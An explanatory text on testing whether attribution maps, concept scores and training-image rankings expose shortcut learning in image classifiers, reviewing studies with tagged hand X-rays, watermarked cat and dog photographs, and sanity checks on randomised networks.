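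*Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) uses two measures that separate these cases. *Mass accuracy* is the share of attribution inside the correct region, much like the attribution percentage. *Rank accuracy* is the share of the K highest-scoring pixels that are inside the region, where K is the number of pixels in the region. In the watermark example, mass accuracy is 17% and rank accuracy is 100%. Rank accuracy is more useful when the artifact is small and the inspector looks mainly at the brightest spots. The attribution percentage is more informative when the region is large, or when faint attribution over the whole picture might persuade someone that the network also uses the bird.

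Neither measure includes the inspector's judgement. Adebayo and colleagues asked 54 people to use a dog-breed classifier's predictions and maps to rate whether a company should sell it, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). With gradient maps, the median rating was 4 for a sound model and 2 for one that relied on the background. With Integrated Gradients maps, it was 3 for both, even though that method's maps of the planted backgrounds had been among the closest to the ideal. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022) examines the even harder case in which inspectors don't know what the shortcut might be.

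### A dry run with a planted artifact

Zhou and colleagues recommend testing an explanation method on a model with a known shortcut before relying on it for a real one. A hospital that wanted to check its X-ray classifier for tags, for example, could do the following:

1. Copy the dataset, reassign the labels at random and add a tag according to the new labels.
2. Train a network of the same design as the real classifier, and confirm that its accuracy is well above the bound.
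3. Draw maps with the method and settings intended for the audit, for images with and without the tag.
4. Check whether the tag stands out, ideally by showing the maps to the people who will do the audit.

The hospital could repeat the exercise with most of the real labels intact, as Bastings and colleagues did, to see whether the method still highlights the tag when the network has also learned the signs of disease. It would then have to confirm separately that the network relies on the tag, by adding and removing tags. A second control, with tags placed at random, would show whether the method highlights a tag that the network has no reason to use.

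If the method misses the planted tag, the hospital can't treat clean maps of the real classifier as evidence that it ignores tags. If the method finds the tag, the hospital learns only that it can detect tags of that kind. To test for something else, such as a difference in contrast between scanners, the hospital would have to think of that difference first and then plant it in another dry run.

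## Hand X-rays with a tag the inspector does not know about

An inspector who suspects that a network relies on hospital tags can plant a tag and check whether the maps highlight it, but one who has never thought of tags would have to discover them from the explanations. Julius Adebayo and three colleagues tested explanation methods in both situations in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022). In their example, an engineer receives a network for detecting knee arthritis shortly before a hospital starts to use it, and doesn't know that the network relies on a tag in the X-rays.

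Earlier results might have conflicted because some inspectors knew what to look for and others didn't. The experimenters knew when LIME exposed the snow behind the wolves, and when the 2020 study by Adebayo and colleagues found that attribution maps gave weight to planted backgrounds. But in several user studies, participants often didn't know, and they struggled to find a model's flaws with the help of explanations.

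### Three datasets and three shortcuts

The main dataset has 13,907 X-rays of children's hands, from a 2017 competition held by the Radiological Society of North America. Radiologists use such images to judge how mature a child's bones are, and the networks had to sort them into five stages of development. The second dataset has 8,260 knee X-rays with arthritis grades from 0 to 4, and the third has photographs of ten dog breeds. The researchers planted three shortcuts, one at a time:

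- a tag with the letters "MGH", like one that a hospital might use
- a pair of vertical stripes
- a blurred background

Each shortcut was tied to a single class, pre-puberty for the hands and grade 2 for the knees. The researchers call the tag and the stripes "visible" and the blur "non-visible". A person can see the blur when comparing two pictures, but would probably not notice it otherwise.

### The spurious score

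A network trained on tagged images may still ignore the tag, so the researchers measured how much each network relied on it. They took images without the shortcut that the network did not assign to the shortcut's class, added the shortcut, and counted how often the prediction switched to that class. If $x$ is an image, $x + c$ is the same image with shortcut $c$ added, and $j$ is the class that goes with the shortcut, the *spurious score* of a network $f$ is

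$$\text{SC}_{c,j}(f) = P\big(f(x + c) = j \;\big|\; f(x) \neq j\big).$$

Suppose a network assigns 800 untagged hand X-rays to stages other than pre-puberty, and adding a tag switches 720 of them to pre-puberty. Its spurious score is 720/800, or 0.9. The researchers classed a network as flawed if its score was above 0.85 for one of the shortcuts, and as clean if its score was below 0.1 for all three shortcuts and every class.

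This check is stricter than the one in the 2020 study, which tested a network on backgrounds without animals. Here the image still shows an older child's hand, so the tag has to affect the network's output more than the bones do. But the thresholds leave out every network between 0.1 and 0.85, and a network that has learned both the bones and the tag could easily fall in that range.

### Three comparisons between maps

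The researchers could compare maps from flawed and clean networks on images with and without the shortcut. In the table, $E$ is the map, $S$ is the similarity between two maps, and $m$ is an ideal map that assigns all importance to the shortcut.

| Measure | Comparison | Desired value |
|---|---|---|
| Known-signal detection | $S(E_{\text{flawed}}(x + c),\ m)$ | High |
| Cause for concern | $S(E_{\text{flawed}}(x),\ E_{\text{clean}}(x))$ | Low |
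| False alarm | $S(E_{\text{clean}}(x + c),\ E_{\text{flawed}}(x + c))$ | Low |
| False alarm, ideal map | $S(E_{\text{clean}}(x + c),\ m)$ | Low |

The known-signal detection measure applies to an inspector who suspects tags and chooses a tagged image. A high value means that the flawed network's map highlights the tag. The cause-for-concern measure applies to an inspector who sees only images without tags. If the flawed network's maps of these images look just like a clean network's, the inspector cannot detect the flaw from them. The false alarm measure tests whether a clean network's map of a tagged image makes the network look flawed.

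The researchers measured similarity with the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of two images. Following a rule of thumb, they treated scores of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and more than 0.75 as high.

### Results for the tag and the blur

The researchers tested three methods that earlier experiments had also used, along with Guided Backprop, a variant of the input gradient that discards negative values at each layer on the way back through the network. These are the results for the tag on hand X-rays:

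| Measure | Input gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backprop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known-signal detection | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Cause for concern | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| False alarm | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| False alarm, ideal map | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |

All four methods highlighted the tag when it was in the image. Guided Backprop scored highest on this, but it also scored highest on the measures that should be low, so its maps looked fairly similar whichever network they came from. Adebayo and colleagues had seen a related problem in 2020, when they reset the network's later layers and the maps from some methods that alter the backward pass did not change.

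When an image has no tag, the maps can't highlight one, and they are poor at showing that a prediction depends on its absence, as with the missing watermarks on the bird photographs. The researchers conclude that none of the methods reveals the tag or the stripes to someone who has only such images.

In a real audit, an inspector who knows nothing about tags may still open a tagged image by chance. If a share $p$ of the images has tags and the inspector opens $n$ images at random, the chance of seeing at least one tag is $1 - (1-p)^n$. With tags on 20% of the images, as on the horse photographs, an inspector who opens ten images has an 89% chance of seeing a tag. With tags on 1%, the chance is about 10%. Cause for concern therefore describes the worst case, in which the inspector sees no tagged images. The researchers who discovered the horse tag didn't know about it beforehand either, but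 many of the pictures they examined had it.

The false alarm scores suggest that even when an inspector opens a tagged image, a highlighted tag may be weak evidence that the network relies on it. On hand X-rays, the input gradient's maps scored 0.65 for similarity to the ideal map with flawed networks and 0.56 with clean ones. On dog photographs, the clean networks' maps were closer to the ideal map than the flawed networks' maps (0.76 against 0.71), although the clean networks ignored the tag. A highlighted tag in those photographs would have been almost useless for telling the two kinds of network apart.

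A later experiment with watermarked cats and dogs tests whether salience causes such false alarms. Some of these alarms may also be partly correct. *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models* (2025) describes a network trained to recognise emotions in speech from recordings in which coughs indicated the correct answer. The explanations located the coughs well, with an average AUROC of 0.92. In an example from a network trained on the original recordings, the explanation also gave the cough some weight, perhaps because the unfamiliar sound had slightly changed the network's output. A tag could likewise shift a clean network's scores without changing its answer, and the spurious score counts only changes in the answer.

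For the blur, known-signal detection was only 0.13 to 0.21 on the hand X-rays and did not exceed 0.35 on any dataset. A blur is a relation between neighbouring pixels, so no single background pixel shows it, and the inspector would have to recognise it from scores spread over a large area. This agrees with the bird experiments, in which attribution methods also did poorly on artifacts that are hard to see. How poorly they did on the blur is less certain, because an appendix table for what appears to be the same comparison gives values of 0.49 to 0.92.

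### How much a similarity score can show

Three of the cause-for-concern scores for the tag are between 0.35 and 0.39, which is weak similarity by the researchers' own rule of thumb. Taken at face value, these scores mean the flawed networks' maps differed from the clean networks' maps even on images without tags. A good explanation method should produce this difference, yet the researchers count these results as failures.

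The low scores may just reflect noise. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) shows that random speckle in two maps lowers their SSIM, and that SSIM can't distinguish this from a real change in the network's behavior. Gradient maps are speckled, so two clean networks with different random starting weights might also produce maps with a similarity of 0.37. The researchers trained five networks of each kind and could have made this comparison, but their tables don't include it.

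SSIM can also be misleadingly high. In a reply to the 2022 study, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, tested the measures on maps made of pure noise. The noise scored 0.965 on known-signal detection, only slightly below a perfect map. Adebayo's team had found the opposite, with a similarity below 0.00023 between two random images. The formula for SSIM may explain how both can happen:

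$$\text{SSIM}(a, b) = \frac{(2\mu_a\mu_b + C_1)(2\sigma_{ab} + C_2)}{(\mu_a^2 + \mu_b^2 + C_1)(\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2 + C_2)}.$$

Here $\mu$ is average brightness, $\sigma^2$ is the variance, $\sigma_{ab}$ is the covariance of the two pictures, and $C_1$ and $C_2$ are small constants that prevent division by zero. If two unrelated patterns have the same average brightness and $C_2$ is 0.0009, a common choice when pixels run from 0 to 1, their similarity is 0.04 when each has a variance of 0.01. It rises to 0.82 when each has a variance of 0.0001, because $C_2$ is then larger than the two variances combined. The scale of the maps can therefore affect the similarity as much as their content does.

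SSIM also does not measure what a person would notice, as *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), an earlier paper that Adebayo also led, acknowledges. An inspector usually has one network and no clean version to compare it with, so a map could look sensible even if it differs greatly from a clean network's map. For this reason, the researchers' conclusion about unknown shortcuts may well be right, but the cause-for-concern scores are weak evidence for it.

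### Concepts and training images

The researchers also tested TCAV, which requires the user to choose the concepts. A radiologist marked six regions of the hand that doctors use to judge bone age, such as the wrist and the finger joints. The researchers used each region and each shortcut as a concept.

They compared the scores of flawed and clean networks with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which checks whether two sets of numbers could come from the same distribution. The test distinguished the flawed networks from the clean ones when the concept was the tag or the stripes, but not when it was the blur. Scores for the six anatomical concepts did not differ significantly between flawed and clean networks, so an inspector who tested only anatomy would have found nothing wrong. The lack of a significant difference doesn't prove that there was none. TCAV was also less prone to false alarms than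 the attribution maps.

Choosing concepts automatically might remove the need to suspect the tag first. ACE, a method that uses image segments as concepts, isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples and did not work for the stripes or the blur. Later work on sound has been more successful. Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts*, collected cues that recur across many explanations for a person to review. They report that this reliably uncovered planted shortcuts, such as using laughter to detect applause.

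The third kind of explanation ranked training images using influence functions. Influence estimates can be inaccurate for deep networks, so the researchers trained simple linear models to imitate the networks and used the linear models to rank the images. For a tagged test image, tagged training images took up more of the top ranks when the network was flawed than when it was clean. An inspector could notice this, but only after choosing a tagged test image.

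The rankings could also give false reassurance. A common check is the share of top-ranked training images that belong to the same class as the test image. The flawed networks scored better than the clean ones on this check because their rankings filled with tagged images, which all belong to one class.

### A study with 200 participants

The researchers then asked 200 people to judge dog-breed classifiers. About half had trained a machine-learning model before. All participants rated how likely they were to recommend each model for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers randomly split them into two groups and told only one group that there might be shortcuts. Some participants saw SmoothGrad maps, TCAV scores or a ranking of training images, and a control group saw only the model's predictions. The table gives the median ratings.

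| Explanation | Clean model, not told | Clean model, told | Flawed model, not told | Flawed model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4* | 4* | 3* | 3 |
| TCAV | 4* | 3 | 3* | 2* |
| Training images | 3* | 3 | 3* | 3 |

An asterisk marks a statistically significant result. Only participants who saw TCAV scores and knew about possible shortcuts rejected the flawed model, with a median of 2. TCAV may have an advantage here because it scores the tag separately, so participants looking for a tag don't have to interpret a map.

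The explanations had some effect on participants who had not heard about shortcuts, although the researchers conclude that none worked for this group because no median fell below 3. The median for the flawed model was 4 without explanations and 3 with any of the three kinds, a significant difference in each case. With SmoothGrad and TCAV, the clean model kept its median of 4, so these participants rated it higher than the flawed one, which the control group did not do. The training images lowered both medians to 3, which looks more like general distrust. A median of 3 is still a weak warning that might not stop a company from using the model.

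The question may have missed some detections, because a person can notice a shortcut and still recommend the model. In pilot studies for *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* (Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues, 2022), people considered a model fit for use even when they knew it was biased. The researchers therefore asked the 240 participants in the main study which of five attributes mattered to the network instead. The participants saw drawings of two invented animals that differed in the position of their legs. One of the five attributes was the animal's colour, which the researchers had linked to the species.

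The share of correct answers was 80.8% when participants saw pictures sorted by the network's output, with no explanation method. It was 84.5% with counterfactual images, which was not significantly better, and only 32.2% with automatically discovered concepts. The counterfactual images helped more people recognise that colour mattered (82.3% against 59.2%). But they also changed the background slightly, and more people wrongly concluded that it mattered, a false alarm much like those on the attribution maps. The participants also had a list of attributes to consider, which an inspector facing an unknown shortcut would not have.

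Maps alone can sometimes be enough. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, used a network that told wolves from huskies by the background. People studied some of its predictions, with or without maps, then predicted its answers on new pictures without maps. In the last of three sessions, they were right 62.9% of the time if they had studied without maps, 78.0% with SmoothGrad and 84.1% with Grad-CAM. Maps unrelated to the network gave 61.4%, so the benefit did not come just from having something extra to look at.

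Every picture of a wolf or husky has a background, so people could see the shortcut in any example they studied. According to *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), the network had also misclassified half of the examples. An auditor looking for a rare tag in a classifier that scores well on its test set would have neither advantage.

### Reading explanations with a classifier

Explanations might contain evidence of a shortcut that people fail to see. Cardozo and colleagues tested this by replacing the human inspector with a classifier. For each shortcut, they did the following:

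1. Train 100 networks that rely on the shortcut and 100 that don't.
2. Generate explanations from 70 networks of each kind.
3. Train a classifier to tell from an explanation whether the network behind it relies on the shortcut.
4. Test the classifier on explanations from the other 60 networks, using new images.

The classifier's accuracy is the Explainer Divergence Score. A score of 50% means that it could only guess. The idea comes from information theory. If half of the explanations come from each kind of network, the lowest average loss that any classifier can reach, measured in bits, is

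$$1 - D_{\text{JS}}(P_{\text{flawed}}, P_{\text{clean}}),$$

where $P_{\text{flawed}}$ and $P_{\text{clean}}$ are the distributions of explanations from the two kinds of network. The Jensen–Shannon divergence $D_{\text{JS}}$ is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. Cardozo and colleagues found the loss hard to estimate reliably, so they used accuracy instead. Accuracy also puts different kinds of explanation on the same scale, whereas the measures in the 2022 study use SSIM for maps and statistical tests for concepts and training images.

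The researchers planted a small square, a stripe or random noise in two collections of simple computer-generated images, one of flat shapes and one of three-dimensional shapes. The explanations were maps from Integrated Gradients, rankings of training images, and concepts extracted from the network.

| Pictures and shortcut | Maps | Training images | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat shapes, square | 79.9% | 88.7% | 71.5% |
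| Flat shapes, stripe | 83.1% | 88.1% | 70.7% |
| Flat shapes, noise | 71.7% | 79.5% | 74.4% |
| 3D shapes, square | 100% | 67.5% | 59.5% |
| 3D shapes, stripe | 99.6% | 86.7% | 72.0% |
| 3D shapes, noise | 98.7% | 70.3% | 56.9% |

All of the scores are above chance. Even from maps of images that neither contained the shortcut nor belonged to its class, the classifier was right at least 98% of the time for three-dimensional shapes and 59% to 69% of the time for flat ones. Cardozo and colleagues saw nothing in the maps of the three-dimensional shapes from which a person could tell that the network was flawed.

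This answers part of the 2022 study's argument, because explanations of images without the shortcut can evidently contain information about it. But the classifier learned from 140 networks that the researchers already knew relied on the same shortcut. A hospital that could train such a set of networks would already know which shortcut to look for, and a classifier trained to recognise reliance on a square might not recognise reliance on a scanner's contrast.

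The classifier may not have detected reliance on the shortcut, either. Cardozo and colleagues also made artificial "ideal" maps that highlighted the shortcut exactly as they thought a perfect method should. The classifier scored 82.3% on these, less than on the real maps of three-dimensional shapes, although the two tasks differed. The real maps must have contained additional clues. Training on altered pictures may change a network in many small ways that show up in its maps, and the classifier could have used those changes as its own shortcut.

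### Tracing a prediction to part of a training image

A tag that is missing from the test image may still be in the training images. *Training feature attribution* looks for it there by finding the training images that most affect a prediction and then highlighting the parts of those images that matter most. *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts* (Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues, 2021) developed the method for text, and *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (Bacha and George, 2025) adapted it to images.

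Bacha and George measure the link between a training image $z$ and a test image $t$ by comparing how each would change the network's parameters $\theta$ during training:

$$S(z, t) = \cos\big(\nabla_\theta L(z),\ \nabla_\theta L(t)\big).$$

The score is positive if training on $z$ would reduce the loss on $t$, and negative if it would increase that loss. The map is the gradient of this score with respect to the pixels of the training image, so it highlights the pixels that most affect the score. Bacha and George smooth the map with SmoothGrad.

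Training feature attribution was tested on a network trained to tell sheep from cows. The training pictures of sheep had a red square added to the bottom right corner. The test pictures had no added square, and the network often mistook the sheep in them for cows. For one of these mistakes, Grad-CAM mainly highlighted the sheep, so an inspector could not have learned about the square from its map. Training feature attribution found training pictures of sheep with the square, and its map highlighted the square.

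This shows that the method can expose a patch that is absent from the test image, but it is only one example. In a larger test, Bacha and George added a patch to between 0% and 100% of the training pictures of dogs and examined test pictures of ships with the same patch. As the share of patched dog pictures rose, the network mistook more of these ships for dogs, and more of the strongest attribution fell on the patch in the training images. Since the patch was also in the test pictures, an ordinary attribution map might have found it too.

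The method also needs a suitable test image to start from. In the sheep example, this was an image of a sheep that the network misclassified because the square was missing. If every sheep image in the test set had contained the square, there would have been no such mistake to start from. Pezeshkpour and colleagues call the need for a good validation set the biggest caveat to their approach.

They also tested whether the method helps people, in a study with nine graduate students. They planted words in film reviews to indicate whether each review was positive, and showed the students reviews that the network had misclassified. The students correctly identified 3.7% of the planted words with a ranking of training reviews, 31.6% with Integrated Gradients and 47.0% with training feature attribution. They could also type in their own text to see how the network responded, and did so most often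 with training feature attribution. But they knew they were looking for individual words, and none of them had to decide whether there was a shortcut.

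## Watermarked photographs of cats and dogs

Attribution maps can highlight a tag that the network ignores, as the clean networks' maps of dog photographs did. One possible reason is *salience*. A tag is often bright with sharp edges, and the maps might highlight such areas regardless of what the network has learned. In *Feature salience* (2026), Benedict Clark, Marta Oliveira, Rick Wilming and Stefan Haufe tested this with networks that had learned to use a watermark and networks that had not.

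### Three sets of training pictures

The researchers took 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs, each 128 pixels square. They made a pale, translucent watermark from a logo and some text, and in the main experiment they always placed it at the top centre. They prepared three versions of the collection:

- 80/20: the watermark is on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats
- 50/50: it is on half of the dogs and half of the cats
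- none: no picture has it

They trained 25 small convolutional networks on each version. In the 80/20 version, the watermark is a shortcut, and a rule that used only the watermark would have an AUROC of 0.80. In the 50/50 version, the watermark doesn't help predict the animal. The table shows how well the networks told cats from dogs on each kind of test picture.

| Training version | 80/20 test | 50/50 test | Test without watermarks |
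|---|---|---|---|
| 80/20 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| 50/50 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| None | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The 80/20 networks scored best on 80/20 data and worst on 50/50 data, so they had learned the shortcut. They did better on data without watermarks, probably because the missing watermark lowered every picture's "dog" score and left the ranking of the pictures much the same. On 50/50 data, the networks mistook some watermarked cats for dogs and some unwatermarked dogs for cats.

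The 50/50 networks did equally well on all three tests. The networks trained without watermarks could not have learned the shortcut, but their AUROC fell from 0.90 to 0.87 or 0.85 when watermarks appeared. The unfamiliar mark evidently affected their output somewhat.

### Four reasons for a bright watermark

To compare the maps, the researchers defined the *relative importance on the watermark* (RIW). It is the average attribution of a pixel in the watermark divided by the average attribution of a pixel in the whole picture:

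$$\text{RIW} = \frac{\frac{1}{|W|}\sum_{i \in W} a_i}{\frac{1}{D}\sum_{i=1}^{D} a_i}.$$

Here $a_i$ is the absolute attribution of pixel $i$, averaged over the three colours, $W$ is the set of watermark pixels, and $D$ is the number of pixels in the picture. An RIW of 1 means the watermark's share of the total attribution equals its share of the pixels. The watermark covers 12% of the picture, so an RIW of 2 means it gets about 24% of the total attribution.

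The researchers considered four reasons why a map might highlight the watermark. Each predicts a different pattern.

| Reason | Predicted pattern |
|---|---|
| Informativeness: the feature predicts the label | RIW is highest for the 80/20 networks, and similar with and without the watermark, because its absence is also a clue |
| Suppression: the feature helps the network remove noise | RIW is higher for the 50/50 networks than for those trained without watermarks, and probably a little lower than for the 80/20 networks |
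| Novelty: the feature was not in the training pictures | RIW is high only when a network trained without watermarks is given one |
| Salience: the feature stands out in the picture | RIW is higher on watermarked pictures for all the networks, with little difference between them |

They also allowed for a mixture of these or some other cause. Maps that followed the first pattern would help someone find shortcuts, while those that followed the last would mostly show what the picture looks like.

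### What the maps highlighted

The researchers made a watermarked copy of every unmarked test picture and used five methods to draw maps of both versions. The methods were Integrated Gradients, two variants of Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP-ε and LRP-αβ), Gradient SHAP and Deconvolution. LRP-ε is close to the simple proportion rule, and LRP-αβ had the settings that the horse study used for its neural network. Gradient SHAP estimates SHAP values from gradients. Deconvolution passes the score back through the network and drops negative values on the way.

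The table gives the average RIW for pictures of cats. The last column gives the range across the three kinds of network for the same pictures without the watermark. The results for dogs were similar.

| Method | 80/20 networks | 50/50 networks | Trained without watermarks | Unmarked pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 1.38 | 1.36 | 1.82 | 1.06–1.24 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.89 | 1.72 | 2.44 | 1.03–1.17 |
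| Gradient SHAP | 1.87 | 1.70 | 2.38 | 1.03–1.16 |
| LRP-ε | 1.97 | 1.76 | 2.32 | 1.08–1.19 |
| LRP-αβ | 2.11 | 1.77 | 3.18 | 0.99–1.13 |

Every method highlighted the watermark for every kind of network. The scores were highest for networks trained on images without watermarks, so anyone who treated a highlighted watermark as a sign of a shortcut would have been most suspicious of the networks that could not have learned it. Results were similar when the researchers placed the watermark at random positions.

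The presence of a watermark in the test picture explained between 45% (Deconvolution) and 67% (LRP-ε) of the variation in RIW. The training version explained 8% to 31%, largely because networks trained without watermarks had high scores. When only the 80/20 and 50/50 networks were compared, which differ in whether the watermark was a shortcut, the training version explained at most 3%.

That last figure understates how informative the maps are, because it is a share of the variation across all the test pictures, half of which had no watermark to highlight. A rough calculation from the published averages and standard errors suggests that training explains 10 to 20% of the variation among watermarked pictures alone. Each method also gave a higher average RIW for the 80/20 networks than for the 50/50 networks. The maps therefore contain some information about the shortcut, but an inspector with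 a single network could not do much with it, since an RIW of 1.8 from Integrated Gradients, for example, would be unremarkable for either kind of network.

The low scores on unmarked pictures are weaker evidence for salience. Under the informativeness hypothesis, the 80/20 networks' maps should have highlighted the empty space where a watermark could be, and they barely did. But the bird photographs had shown that maps are poor at revealing when a network relies on a watermark's absence, even when it must be doing so.

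### Edges, brightness and inverted colours

If salience drives the maps, a simple image filter should produce something similar without any network. The researchers used a Laplace filter, which compares each pixel with its four neighbours:

$$x_{i-1,j} + x_{i+1,j} + x_{i,j-1} + x_{i,j+1} - 4x_{i,j}.$$

The filter's output is zero where the brightness is constant and large at sharp edges. Used as a map of the watermarked cats, it had an RIW of 1.79, about the same as Integrated Gradients for the 80/20 and 50/50 networks. The picture's own pixel values, used as a map, had an RIW of 1.40. The filter's output also looked much like the attribution maps, which a similar RIW alone does not guarantee.

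An edge filter can even beat explanation methods at finding the part of a picture that determines its label. *XAI-TRIS* (Clark, Wilming and Haufe, 2023) tested 16 methods on artificial pictures labelled by the shape of a small pattern of blocks. When the pattern could be anywhere and the background noise was smooth, the Laplace filter located it better than nearly all of the methods. The researchers advise some caution about this result, because they had to make the blocks stand out strongly for the networks to learn the task. An edge filter does well when the feature that determines the label is also the sharpest thing in the picture. An explanation method that responds to salience will do well for the same reason, and may then fail when that feature is blurred.

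Next, the researchers separated edges from brightness by training new networks on data in which 0 stood for white and 1 for black, the reverse of the usual encoding. This changes neither the scene nor its edges. The networks classified about as well as before, but many of the maps changed. With Gradient SHAP and LRP-ε, adding the watermark now lowered the attribution in the watermarked area. The same happened with Integrated Gradients for the 80/20 and 50/50 networks. With Deconvolution and LRP-αβ, the watermark still raised it.

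This is partly because Integrated Gradients gives little attribution to pixels close to its baseline, which is usually zero. A pale watermark normally has pixel values far from zero, but the reversal brings them close to zero. LRP-ε has the same weakness because, in some common networks, it is equivalent to multiplying the gradient by the pixel value. A person would find the watermark equally salient either way, but the attribution it receives from these methods depends partly on the size of its pixel values. A different baseline might give different results.

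A second experiment changed the lightness of whole pictures. The researchers used 15,000 photographs of animals and 15,000 of vehicles, stored as hue, lightness and saturation. In the version with a shortcut, they darkened half of the animals and brightened half of the vehicles. In the balanced version, they darkened a quarter of each class and brightened another quarter. Networks trained with the shortcut had an AUROC of 0.97 on data with the same shortcut and 0.64 on balanced data. This drop is larger than the one in the watermark experiment, as expected, because lightness alone could give an AUROC of about 0.88.

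For each map, the researchers measured how much of the attribution went to the lightness values. With four of the five methods, this share was higher for brightened pictures and lower for darkened ones, regardless of which pictures the network was trained on. Deconvolution did better, because its share rose for both darkened and brightened pictures when lightness was a shortcut and changed little when it was not. But this success did not carry over to the watermark experiment, where deconvolution barely distinguished the 80/20 networks from the 50/50 ones.

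### Networks with random weights

Researchers had noticed the resemblance to edge filters years earlier. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) tested whether the maps depended on what a network had learned. The researchers replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output back, and compared the maps before and after. A network with random weights has learned nothing about birds, so its map of a bird should look different from the trained network's.

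The input gradient and Grad-CAM passed this test. The maps from Guided Backprop hardly changed, even when all the weights were random. Integrated Gradients gave a mixed result. The outline of the bird remained visible after the researchers randomised several blocks of layers, but the signs of the attributions changed almost at once.

In a second test, the researchers shuffled the training labels and trained networks until the networks had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. These networks had learned no real connection between the pictures and their labels. The Integrated Gradients maps still showed the shapes of the handwritten digits clearly enough that an analyst might have mistaken them for sensible explanations.

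The paper explains the edges using a network with one convolutional layer. Each unit looks at a small patch of the picture and is either on or off. The gradient at a pixel depends only on the weights and on which nearby units are on. All the units are in the same state across an area of uniform colour, but some are on and others off at an edge, so the gradient is constant within the area and changes at the edge. The edges can therefore show up on the map even if the weights are random.

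Developers of the methods disputed parts of this work. Mukund Sundararajan and Ankur Taly, two of the inventors of Integrated Gradients, replied to an early version, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018). That version had reported that the maps of handwritten digits stayed almost perfectly correlated as the weights became random. In *A Note about* (Sundararajan and Taly, 2018), they traced the result to two choices in the analysis:

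- About 80% of the pixels in these pictures are black. With a black baseline they all receive zero attribution from any network, so any two maps agree on them. Without these pixels, the correlation fell to about 0.4.
- The analysis ignored whether attributions were positive or negative. With the signs restored, the correlation fell to zero.

The remaining 0.4 came from the picture, because Integrated Gradients multiplies by the same pixel values in both maps. Sundararajan and Taly did not claim to have shown that the method was trustworthy, and they agreed that people see the picture on the screen, not the correlations. The final version of the sanity checks reported results with and without signs.

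Another objection was that if a photograph contains one object in the centre, a random network and a trained one may both respond to it, and both maps may be correct. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, therefore used pictures with two objects, only one of which mattered for the task. For example, they combined a digit with a rectangle or circle, and trained one network to name the digit and another to identify the added shape. Guided Backprop now highlighted the right object for each trained network, and its maps differed from those of a random network.

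*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, co-written by developers of LRP, adds that randomising the later layers leaves much of the network intact, so the early layers still respond strongly to the same parts of the picture. Many networks also have connections that skip a layer, so randomising that layer may hardly change the output. An accurate map should then hardly change either. The paper accepts the test as a check on whether a method responds to the network at all, but not as a way to rank the methods that pass.

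The watermark experiment avoids most of these objections. It compares fully trained networks instead of damaged ones, and the watermark is not the object that the network has to recognise. However, the objections to ignoring signs and to using a zero baseline still apply.

### Limits of the watermark experiment

Ignoring the signs could hide a useful difference. In the 80/20 networks, the watermark counts towards "dog", so its attributions for that class might be mostly positive. In the 50/50 networks, positive and negative attributions within the watermark might cancel out. The researchers took absolute values because they wanted a class-independent measure of importance. They did not report whether signed totals separated the networks better.

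The researchers tested only one general type of network, with three convolutional layers, and used the default settings of the explanation software. Tuning the settings might have helped, but they point out that tuning requires examples in which one already knows what the map should highlight. Someone looking for an unknown shortcut has no such examples. A method tuned to highlight cats might also hide a watermark that the network uses.

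The researchers also did not control what the networks learned about the animals. A network might give a cat's face more attribution than the watermark. RIW compares the watermark's attribution with the picture's average, so it does not show whether a person would notice the watermark first.

The shortcut was also fairly weak. The 80/20 networks still had an AUROC of 0.79 when the watermark was uninformative, so they must have relied on the animals too. By contrast, the flawed networks in the hand X-ray experiments usually followed the shortcut rather than the anatomy. If every dog photograph and no cat photograph had carried a watermark, the networks' maps might have differed more.

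Salience cannot explain every map, since the neural network's maps in the horse study did not highlight the copyright tag, even though the other classifier's maps did. Given the watermark experiment, though, a highlighted tag alone is weak evidence that a classifier used the tag. The horse study's finding is secure because removing the tag changed the prediction.

### Useful features that are not shortcuts

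A map can also mislead when it correctly shows that the network uses a feature. Suppose a network has to find $y$ from two measurements. The first is $y$ plus a disturbance $d$, and the second is the disturbance alone:

$$x_1 = y + d, \qquad x_2 = d.$$

The best model is $x_1 - x_2$, which equals $y$. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) includes an example of this form. In a watermarked photograph, $x_1$ might be the brightness of a cat's fur under the watermark, and $x_2$ the brightness that the watermark adds to a plain background nearby.

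If $y = 1$ and $d = 3$, the inputs are 4 and 3, and the gradients are 1 and −1. Multiplying each gradient by its input gives attributions of 4 and −3. Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline gives the same result. In absolute terms, $x_2$ gets 3/7 (43%) of the attribution, although it is a suppressor and contains no information about $y$.

Using $x_2$ is not a shortcut, because a shortcut stops working when its association with the label changes, and $x_2$ has no association with the label. If the disturbance at a new hospital is 30 instead of 3, the model computes 31 − 30 and is still correct. It would fail only if the two measurements no longer shared a disturbance.

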